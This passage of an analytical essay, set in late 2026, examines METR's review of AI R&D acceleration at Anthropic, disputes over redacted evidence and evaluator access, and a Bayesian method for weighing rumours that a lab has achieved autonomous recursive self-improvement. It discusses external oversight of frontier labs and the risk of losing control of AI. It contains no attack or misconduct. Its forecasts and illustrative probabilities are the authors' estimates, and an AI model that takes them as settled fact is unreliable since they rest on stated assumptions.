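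Models with high scores can also do unsatisfactory work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to people. The best models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, averaged 65%. The paper suggests that benchmark results look better than this because developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks, and because benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two new leaders of the ECI in November and found that neither met Epoch's standard for an employee. Models' ability to do a researcher's job might improve faster or more slowly than their index scores.

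The most serious gap is that outsiders cannot test internal models. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. As a result, the public Astra series goes straight from September's model to November's. If a lab uses its best models for three months before releasing them, and its rate of progress doubles today, its public scores would stay on the old trend for those three months. The change would then take perhaps another six months to stand out from the noise.

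## METR's review of Anthropic from the inside

A reviewer inside a lab can assess unreleased models, which public benchmarks miss. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published a week later, concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. The report opens with a warning that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

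### What METR could see

Anthropic gave METR measurements from the main stages of training, the compute used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, its analyses of how much AI sped up the work, and forecasts for a future model. METR also reviewed figures on staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team's time equalled about two and a half full-time posts.

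The data on unreleased models were especially valuable. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had completed three training runs since July, for systems METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Brinsa notes that METR also knew when most employees had gained access to an unreleased model. With that date, METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

METR worked from records and interviews. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them. It could ask how Anthropic had run the tests but could not repeat them. Inventing scores would have been reckless for a company about to sell shares, especially while its researchers were answering METR's questions. A subtler problem, such as testing the newer models with a better harness, would have been harder to notice.

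Anthropic could also turn down individual requests. Midway through the review, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check mattered little for the question of speed, but dropping it shows that Anthropic controlled the scope of the review.

METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR's need for access is probably a greater pressure, because it cannot do such reviews unless labs give it access. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It therefore had a reason to be lenient with Anthropic, which makes its criticism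 of the company somewhat more credible.

### How much faster the models were improving

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as writing that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. Other ways of estimating the acceleration give quite different results.

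| Estimated acceleration | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | METR's main analysis of AECI scores |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | AECI scores under other choices of analysis |
| 1.4 | An analysis that includes other developers' models |
| About 2 (1.3 to 3) | METR's overall judgement, which also draws on redacted evidence |

The confidence interval in the first row understates the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. METR also had to assume how difficulty is distributed across tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on that assumption, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

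The estimate depends heavily on how difficult the analyst assumes the test to be. Suppose a lab's best model scores 150 on an index like Epoch's, and a year later a new model solves half the tasks in a much harder test. The new model's index score then equals the difficulty of that test. If the analyst puts the difficulty at 165, the lab has gained 15 points, an ordinary year's progress, but if the analyst puts it at 180, the same answers amount to two years' progress in one. At the bottom of METR's range, Anthropic has hardly accelerated, so the benchmark scores cannot establish a doubling without other evidence.

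The unreleased models did help METR tell a lasting change of pace from a single jump. Suppose one model lands 5 points above a trend of 15 points a year. Models that arrive six months later should still be about 5 points above the old trend if this was a one-off jump, but about 12.5 points above it if the pace has doubled. METR found that Anthropic's newer internal models made a lasting change look more plausible.

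The measured acceleration also depends on Anthropic's earlier pace, and METR acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% higher than the measured one, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

The estimate of 1.4 is perhaps the most serious challenge to the headline figure. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, counts it among the review's important limitations. At 1.4, Anthropic would have made about 17 months of progress in the last 12, compared with 23 at 1.9. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later gains look too large. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so comparisons on those benchmarks would understate Anthropic's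 progress.

The true figure is closer to 1.4 if the earlier scores were too low, and closer to 1.9 if other companies' tuning explains the gap. Epoch's public index, on which progress across Anthropic's Opus models sped up by nearly 30%, fits 1.4 better. But the index leaves out Models 2, 3 and 4, which are the main reason to think the change will last.

All these figures concern well-specified tasks, where people can state what counts as success and check the result. Labs can train models directly on such tasks, so models may improve at them faster than at open-ended work. METR gave this as one reason it might have overestimated the acceleration. It also saw evidence that the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world impact, which would make METR's estimate too low. Both possibilities are hard to test with increasingly saturated benchmarks.

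Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project settled on a doubling. METR explained that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to compensate. This explanation appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz found it surprising that so many people were surprised by METR's result.

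A reviewer deserves a little more trust when its conclusion goes against its own expectations. But METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range, so the review does not clearly prove him wrong.

### How METR inferred the cause

A faster pace could have many causes, and METR had no trial comparing teams that used AI with teams that did not. Its case that AI was responsible rests partly on ruling out other causes and partly on what staff told it.

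Training compute was the easiest alternative explanation to test. Anthropic had been increasing it all along, so it could explain the acceleration only if it had started to grow faster. METR had seen the figures and was confident that training compute was not the reason. This is METR's firmest finding about the cause, but it covers only training. Researchers might also have received more compute for experiments, which could speed up their work without AI doing more of it.

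Hiring was another possible cause of the speedup, and one researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor, Brinsa reports. Like steady growth in compute, steady growth in staff can't explain a change of pace, but faster hiring or better recruits could. METR thought causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The direct evidence that AI was speeding up research came mostly from staff. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that setting up an experiment used to take a day or two, so some were never run, but that staff now tested far more ideas with AI. This is a believable way for AI to speed up research while people remain in charge. METR thought the interviews and staff surveys together suggested that AI was doubling the pace of progress, but found them hard to interpret. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much of the speedup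 came from AI.

METR guessed from all this that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called the judgement substantially uncertain. It worked by elimination, so its estimate attributes to AI the effect of any cause that nobody thought of. METR may have had good evidence against such causes, but readers cannot check because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in Anthropic's pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of that increase, and without AI the pace would still have reached 1.2. AI therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). The next table shows this multiplier for other overall accelerations and AI shares.

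| Overall acceleration | AI's share is 50% | AI's share is 80% | AI's share is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| 2 | 1.3x | 1.7x | 2x |
| 3 | 1.5x | 2.1x | 3x |

The central value matches Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code output, which also implied that AI made research about 1.7 times faster. The two calculations start from different data, so the match gives the 80% some support, but only modest support, because Kwa also works at METR, his code figures are from the second quarter, and two numbers this uncertain could easily agree by luck.

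METR's 80% figure is for the pace in October 2026. AI's share of the extra progress since October 2025 was presumably lower, because METR thinks other causes mattered a good deal at the beginning.

Researchers told METR that AI was speeding up R&D mainly by assisting people. According to Bot Mutiny, they also described "signs of life" suggesting that AI could soon make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, but METR concluded that it could not do so yet. The review is therefore good evidence of measured acceleration and against any claim that Anthropic had reached autonomous AI R&D by October.

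### Whether the pace will keep rising

METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or compute would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its understanding of several possible bottlenecks changed more than once as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell which bottlenecks looked most serious.

The finding still prompted some dramatic forecasts. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the review and saw only the public version. Benjamin Todd, as quoted by Mowshowitz, instead extrapolated Anthropic's figures on research automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might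 do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

Cotra's "if" is important because a single change of pace can't show that progress will keep getting faster. The absence of a visible bottleneck can't show this either, since it means only that METR saw nothing to prevent it. METR did see evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further, which would be expected if the acceleration were compounding. It concluded, more cautiously than the forecasts, that there was a substantial risk that further progress would bring still faster acceleration, and warned that it might be missing important bottlenecks.

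### The dispute over redactions

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish, who is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that disclosing exactly what drives the speedup would give other labs a roadmap and so worsen the risks that concern METR. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive.

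His argument is convincing for a description of a training method, which a rival could copy, but less so for a number such as the yearly improvement in algorithms. Even from that number, though, a rival could infer that a line of research is worth funding. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic might have been able to publish some of these as rough ranges without revealing much, but only someone who has seen them could judge that. McCandlish thought the company had made the right decision and said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

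The redacted evidence does not necessarily strengthen the case for acceleration. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that its public arguments are only the part of the case it was allowed to make. He may be right, because METR did find the redacted evidence more informative. But METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. Another team could have read the same documents and settled on an estimate of 1.4 or 2.5.

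Cotra (2026) raised a more general objection before the review came out, arguing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. Companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could simply verify, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the evidence means as well as whether it is accurate, and other experts need to see the evidence to challenge that decision.

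METR's own work from the spring partly supports her objection. In May, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion about the risk from automated R&D if it had relied on the company's report alone (METR, 2026). Readers of METR's November assessment are in a similar position. They may find its conclusion believable, but the published evidence is too thin to establish it, and they have less outside information than METR had in May.

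The review still has some value because METR saw the evidence, had no payment at stake, could publish its main conclusions freely, and could state where a redaction affected a finding. An anonymous leaker offers none of these assurances, and a lab's own announcement offers at most the first, access to the evidence.

### Anthropic's own threshold

A doubling matters in practice because Anthropic wrote one into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how its safeguards should keep up with its models. The version in force since July defines a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research, rather than faster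 growth in compute or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) notes that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate. METR reviewed both the public and private versions of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

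The August statement and METR's November estimate are not directly comparable, because Anthropic compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI, while METR compared Anthropic's progress with that of earlier years. By METR's central figures, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, so Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" could still have been literally true in October. But the earlier years already included some help from AI, so 1.7 probably understates its full effect. METR's complaint was about the overall impression the public report gave.

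In the week of METR's report, Cotra quoted Anthropic's prospectus as stating that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic was warning that it could soon cross the threshold, and people who cite the filing as an admission that it already had are misreading it. The claim that Anthropic had crossed the threshold is Cotra's own, based on METR's public report and the wording of the policy.

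The difference could matter legally. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a US appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has materialised. Anthropic therefore had a reason to avoid the word "may" unless it could defend the view that it had not yet met both conditions.

Anthropic probably could have defended the view that it had not crossed the threshold. METR measured the acceleration against Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI mattered much. If that pace was 20% above METR's baseline, a doubling by METR's measure is an increase of only about 1.7 times by the policy's. Hiring and other causes may also have contributed a fifth of the acceleration. But the policy also counts an acceleration that Anthropic merely expects, and it requires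 only that AI be a plausible cause, which METR's findings easily support. On this evidence, Anthropic was so close to the threshold that a cautious company would have acted as if it had crossed it.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy. To answer Cotra, Anthropic would need to state which period it used to measure the fastest sustained rate, and how it separates AI's contribution from that of new staff and new ideas.

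### What it would take to repeat the review

A second team with the same access, working separately from METR, would show how much of the result depends on METR's judgement. Reviews at OpenAI and Google DeepMind would help explain the gap between 1.4 and 1.9, because they could include those companies' internal models as well. Each team would need what METR had: compute and staffing records, and the date employees began using each model. It would also help if the teams agreed on the tests and the baseline period before seeing any data. Anthropic could promise to release the redacted evidence after a year or two, when rivals would have less use for it.

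Reviews also need to come quickly and often. METR published only a week after its work at Anthropic ended, but readers of the August risk report didn't learn until November that METR thought the report understated the acceleration. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made about six months' worth of progress in those three months.

Embedded evaluators could shorten that delay. In October, while the review of acceleration was still under way, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" to assess risks. The team has six members with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. It cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.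 The lack of access to architecture could hamper a study of acceleration, because a new architecture is one of the causes of faster progress that evaluators would have to separate from AI's contribution.

The new terms give Anthropic less control over what METR publishes. In the acceleration review, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. Under the embedded arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological section of the August risk report, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic plans three levels of access and has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access.

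Anthropic also still decides whom to let in. Reuters reported, shortly before the announcement, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Anthropic says that evaluators need to be independent and should hold no equity in the lab they assess. METR meets the equity requirement, but it still depends on Anthropic's goodwill for its next review.

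Companies that signed the White House accord in September pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the pledge was voluntary. Mowshowitz wants lawmakers to see METR's full report, and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena might obtain the redacted evidence once, but a law requiring regular audits could go further by letting someone other than the lab choose the auditor and by preventing the lab from dropping a check halfway through.

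Such a law might not give the public more evidence, since auditors would probably have to keep trade secrets confidential. Investors accept this in financial audits, relying on the auditor's opinion without seeing the company's ledgers. But accountants follow detailed common rules about what counts as revenue. Nobody has agreed on comparable rules for measuring how much AI speeds up a lab's research, so two honest auditors could examine the same lab and report very different figures.

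## How to weigh a new report

Few readers of a rumour have METR's access to a lab, but anyone can reach a reasonable estimate in an hour or so by working through seven steps in order:

1. Decide which of the five versions of recursive self-improvement (RSI) the report claims.
2. Set a starting probability for that version before looking at the evidence.
3. Trace the report to the person or account that made it first.
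4. Count only the sources that are independent of one another.
5. For each piece of evidence, estimate how likely it would be if the claim were false.
6. Write down what should appear within weeks or months if the claim is true.
7. Set a date to look again.

The DeepMind rumour as it stood on 12 September 2026 makes a good exercise. By then lyra had posted the hint, Lentils had posted the screenshot, and nobody had verified either. The input probabilities and likelihood ratios below are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

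### The claim and the starting probability

In the post, lyra wrote "RSI" without specifying which meaning was intended. On his blog, Willison defines RSI as "when AI systems help train their successors", and Google already had systems that did this before lyra posted. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) used the term for models that learn as they go. Hassabis had told Axios in January that Google was exploring whether models could "continue to learn out in the wild" after training. A model called "LiveRL" could easily be part of that work.

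Since the rumour could mean such different things, it needs at least two calculations, one for assistance and one for autonomy. Assistance can start at a probability of 99%, because Google had already announced it. Autonomy has to start low, because five weeks earlier Axios had reported that people still chose the research goals across the industry, and Google was behind its main rivals. A starting probability of 2% seems reasonable.

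It helps to write this number down before studying the screenshot. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner similarly recommend starting with how often such things happen in general, then adjusting for the details of the case. People who start with a vivid detail tend to adjust too little.

### The first source

Everything specific in the rumour led back to two anonymous accounts. According to the Xinzhiyuan article on 华尔街见闻, lyra's post quickly drew more than a thousand likes, and half the commenters were trying to find out who lyra was. Those commenters evidently had no track record by which to judge lyra's claims.

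Intelligence services that use NATO's grading system give a source a letter for reliability and its information a number for credibility. lyra would get an F, which means nobody can judge the source's reliability. (An unreliable source gets an E.) Separate grades are useful here because lyra could have had real access to Google's systems and still misunderstood what was there.

Names of real internal models sometimes leak. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that a technical employee at xAI had exposed a key on GitHub that gave access to private models. The models seemed custom-made to handle internal data from SpaceX, Tesla and X. This case makes it more believable that Lentils' screenshot was genuine, but it also shows that a secret model can be built for routine work.

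By 13 September the rumour seemed to have many more sources. Several Chinese sites published the same Xinzhiyuan article, which opened with the question of whether Google had got RSI working. China.com then made the claim firmer without any new information. Its reworded version, credited to Sina Finance and published about six hours after Sina ran the article, opened with the statement that Google seemed to have done so.

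Governments have also mistaken the number of reports for evidence that a claim is true, with far more at stake. Before the Iraq War, US defence intelligence distributed almost 100 reports from a single Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The Silberman–Robb Commission, which investigated the failure, concluded in 2005 that he had made up the laboratories.

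### The calculation

Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, called evidence "diagnostic" if it helps to decide between explanations. His example in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) was a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but hardly helps a doctor decide which illness it is. Similarly, a model name containing "rsi" suggests that DeepMind was working on RSI but is little help in judging how far the work had got.

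Suppose there was a 30% chance of a post like lyra's if DeepMind had an autonomous system. If it did not, an insander might still have exaggerated a smaller advance (5%), an outsider might have guessed from Google's announcement (3%), or someone might have made the story up for attention (2%). These add up to 10%, so the likelihood ratio is 30 divided by 10, or 3. People often forget to count the other ways a report could arise, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

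The screenshot should get a lower ratio, say 1.5, because a fake or an ordinary experiment could also have produced it, and Lentils had probably seen lyra's post. The table applies both ratios to both claims. This overstates the support for the assistance claim, since lyra had little reason to congratulate DeepMind on something Google had already announced.

| Illustrative inputs | Autonomy | Assistance |
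|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 2% | 99% |
| After lyra's post (ratio 3) | 5.8% | 99.7% |
| After the screenshot (ratio 1.5) | 8.4% | 99.8% |

In odds, the autonomy column goes from 2:98 to 6:98 to 9:98. The rumour made the autonomy claim about four times as likely as before, but the claim would still be false in roughly eleven cases out of twelve. The rumour raised the probability of assistance, which people already knew about, by less than one percentage point.

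The next table shows how the result for autonomy depends on the inputs. The combined ratio, 4.5 in the main example, is the product of the two separate ratios.

| Illustrative starting probability | Combined ratio 1.5 | Combined ratio 4.5 | Combined ratio 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 7.0% |
| 2% | 3.0% | 8.4% | 23% |
| 10% | 14% | 33% | 63% |

The starting probability matters most, because reasonable people could disagree about it by a factor of 20. The weight given to lyra's post matters second most. If lyra had a documented record of correct claims about research results, the post might deserve a ratio of 10, which would raise the final figure to 23%. The screenshot hardly matters, because any ratio between 1 and 2 keeps the result between 6% and 11%. The hour is therefore better spent on lyra's record than on the screenshot's formatting.

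### Sources that copy one another

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each one accounts for the evidence already counted. Suppose a reader finds three versions of the Xinzhiyuan article and gives each a ratio of 2, because a news site would be more likely to publish the story if it were true. Together, these ratios multiply the odds by 8 and raise the probability of autonomy from 8% to 42%. The correct ratio for each version is about 1, because the sites would have carried the article whether or not DeepMind had succeeded.

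This problem is harder with the two leak accounts, because nobody knows how closely they were connected. If they were independent and each had a ratio of 3, the probability would be 16%. If Lentils had only built on lyra's hint, it would stay at about 6%. The 8% in the main example assumes something in between. When the connection is unclear, it is safer to calculate both extremes than to assume a single answer.

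### Silence and denials

Silence is evidence only if the speaker would probably have behaved differently had the claim been false. Large companies ignore most rumours. If Google would stay silent 90% of the time about a true rumour and 80% of the time about a false one, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, and its silence raises the probability of autonomy from 8.4% to 9.4%. The longer the silence lasts, the more it counts against the claim. DeepMind's strategy chief, Jasjeet Sekhon, has described RSI as becoming "a key component of the AI investment thesis", according to The Next Web, so Google would have had a commercial reason to reveal a success. If there was a 60% chance that Google would announce a real success within three months, three months without an announcement would lower the probability from 8.4% to about 3.5%. Some probability should remain, because a lab may want to protect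 its methods or avoid alarming regulators.

A denial is stronger evidence if it is specific, comes from someone who would know, and would be embarrassing to retract. Suppose Kavukcuoglu had stated that people chose every research direction at DeepMind and approved every training run. Hundreds of employees could have contradicted him if it were false. If he would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 30% of the time when it was false, the denial would reduce the probability of autonomy to about 3%.

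Kilpatrick's actual reply, that he had no idea which keys lyra meant, was much narrower. He could have written it truthfully whether DeepMind had an autonomous system, an ordinary experiment or nothing at all, so the reply's likelihood ratio for the RSI claim is close to 1. A useful test is whether the denial would still be accurate if the claim were true. For example, a lab that had doubled its pace with AI assistance could accurately say, "We have not achieved full RSI".

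Formal reassurances need the same scrutiny. A company can reach a conclusion that is probably right without supporting it adequately, as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report.

### What should appear next

On 12 September, a reader could have written down three predictions to test whether DeepMind had an autonomous system. If it did, its next flagship model should be well ahead of its rivals' models, its next safety report should describe a large acceleration of research, and employees willing to be named should describe AI choosing and running its own projects. The reader could sensibly have checked these predictions on 31 October and again in December.

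The first relevant statement came within days, in a podcast published on 16 September. Kilpatrick said that a loop in which AI helps to build better AI was starting to appear at DeepMind, and suggested that other leading labs were seeing the same. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* explains that this can mean AI helping researchers to write code, design experiments and evaluate results, which is assistance, possibly with some acceleration. The article also describes Dream-RSI, a framework from DeepMind researchers in which agents build simulators from records of their past searches, so they can try thousands of search strategies without repeating costly experiments. DeepMind was evidently using "RSI" as a label for research methods, which makes the leaked name even less informative.

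Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 68.9% on a benchmark of economically useful work, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.0%, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that Argon trailed Astra on one programming benchmark and Opus 5.5 on a test of command-line tasks. These results are limited evidence against the rumour, because Kilpatrick had called Gemini 4 the company's largest pretraining run, and a run of that size would have started well before September, too early for a brand-new autonomous system to have designed it.

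Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), was a better test because it covered how DeepMind worked, and it found no significant acceleration of research. If the benchmark results are half as likely with autonomy as without it, and the safety report's finding is a fifth as likely, together they divide the odds of autonomy by 10. The probability of autonomy in September then falls from 8.4% to 0.9%, below where it started.

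If Argon had been far ahead, that would not have proved autonomy either, because more compute could have produced the same lead. A good prediction does not also follow from the rival explanations. For example, "Google will release another model soon" would have come true regardless of what lyra knew.

### Weak points of the method

The most obvious objection is that the starting probability is invented. The historical record can do little to fix it. Under a rule of thumb from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if a kind of claim has failed n times and never succeeded, the next one has a 1/(n + 2) probability of succeeding. None of the six earlier claims about achievements established autonomy, so the rule gives 1/8, or 12.5%. It would take 48 failures for the rule to give 2%. The 2% starting figure therefore depends on judgement about Google's position and the state of the technology.

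Invented numbers still have an advantage over words. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". He asked the colleagues who had agreed on this wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Two people who both call a rumour "credible" may disagree just as much without noticing. If they write down numbers, they can find out whether they disagree about how likely the claim was before the report or about the evidence.

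Such a disagreement can persist even when both sides have the same facts. Toner, Beers and colleagues write in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers take the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others consider it a mundane extension of existing tools. Expert opinion doesn't settle the starting probability either. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who thinks that "data and compute bottlenecks" stand in the way. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* reports that in October, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI that they expected full RSI in 3 to 12 months. These staff know more about current systems than outsiders do, but people who expect an early breakthrough may be more willing to give such interviews.

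A single forecaster will struggle to check their own accuracy on rumours. If their 8% estimates are sound, about two in every 25 such rumours should prove true, so they would need dozens of rumours to notice that the estimates were too high or too low. They can score more questions by using the predictions from step 6, which have dates and clear outcomes.

The most serious problem is that the base rate is changing. Old rumours date from a time when autonomous AI research was probably impossible, so their failures are weaker evidence about a time when it might be possible. Suppose that by January 2029 the starting probability for such a rumour about a leading lab has risen to 20%, which would be reasonable for someone who accepts Clark's forecast of 60% for full automation by then. A post and a screenshot with the same combined ratio of 4.5 would then raise it to 53%. But the ratios would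 probably have fallen by then, because a leaked model with "rsi" in its name is routine once every lab has an RSI team. The starting probability and the ratios therefore need re-estimating every few months, and sooner after a finding such as METR's.

### Extraordinary claims and real changes

The maxim "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is best known from the astronomer Carl Sagan, and Al-Sibai put a version of it above her article on Zuckerberg's "glimpses" of self-improvement. In probability terms, an initially improbable claim needs evidence with a high likelihood ratio. Raising a 2% probability to 50% takes a ratio of 49, and raising it to 90% takes 441, whereas the two posts about DeepMind provided 4.5.

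Several modest pieces of evidence can together be enough. Three independent items with a likelihood ratio of only 4 each would give a combined ratio of 64 and raise the claim's probability above 50%. Research logs, an outside evaluator's findings and a detailed account from a named employee could easily do that if they really were independent.

The usual objection to rejecting every such claim is that you will be right nearly every time but wrong on the occasion that matters. If 20 rumours each have an independent 5% chance of being true, there is a 64% chance that at least one is true. A person could therefore be right to disbelieve each rumour and still be badly mistaken in thinking that all of them are false.

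METR's review of Anthropic is a partial example, since it found more acceleration than several well-informed people had expected. Even a sensible forecaster should have moved if the review contained surprising new information, so Mowshowitz went too far in arguing that anyone who had to change their mind a lot because of it must have made a mistake beforehand. But a forecaster who repeatedly underestimates acceleration probably has a starting probability that is too low.

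The maxim and the reply are compatible if people apply the maxim to the right version of the claim. By late 2026, measured acceleration at a frontier lab was no longer an extraordinary claim, but autonomy still was. A sceptic who treats both as equally extraordinary will demand too much evidence for acceleration.

### Acting at 8%

A precaution can make sense even if the claim is probably false. Suppose a step would prevent $1 million of damage if the rumour were true and do nothing if it were false. At a probability of 8.4%, the step is justified if it costs less than $84,000. At the original 2%, the limit is $20,000. Steps that cost less than $20,000 were already justified before the rumour, and those that cost more than $84,000 should wait for better evidence, so the rumour changes the decision only for steps that cost between those two amounts.

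A journalist or researcher can easily save dated copies of the posts and ask Google a question that is hard to evade, such as who chose the last ten large experiments. Google had reason to check its keys and investigate the "deeper" security problems that lyra claimed to have found, because a leak of internal models would be serious even if none of them could improve itself. A regulator could ask for a confidential briefing. All of these steps would also help show whether the rumour was true.

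Governments can justify some larger preparations without believing this rumour, because the preparations take years. Transformer's *California’s surprisingly good AI policy report* describes a 2025 draft that was uncertain about the most extreme risks but warned that the consequences of inaction would be extremely severe if they proved real. The draft recommended transparency rules, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which would also produce better evidence about future rumours. Clark has reprinted an open statement whose signatories think that society may need "the option to buy time". He also summarised a paper on how to halt dangerous AI work, which calls for international tracking of AI hardware to start soon because delay will make it harder. Building the means to halt AI work is a much smaller commitment than halting it, and it would be too late to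 start once a claim of autonomy has been verified.

Steps that are expensive or hard to reverse should wait for verification. At a probability of 8%, it would be wrong to publish the claim as fact, make a large bet on Google's shares or order an emergency shutdown of its training runs. New laws should not depend on a rumour either. ixbt.com reports that Representative Ro Khanna announced a bill in September to ban self-improving AI. Such a law has to specify which version of RSI it forbids, since a ban on AI assistance with research would outlaw the way every frontier lab already works.

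Waiting is also risky, especially if the harm could happen before the check is finished. A government that would need three months to verify a claim of autonomy might reasonably ask a lab for a short pause, while its evaluators look at the research logs, once it thinks the claim is 30% or 40% likely to be true. It should set that threshold in advance, because people will be tempted during an alarming week to adjust the probability to fit what they already want to do.
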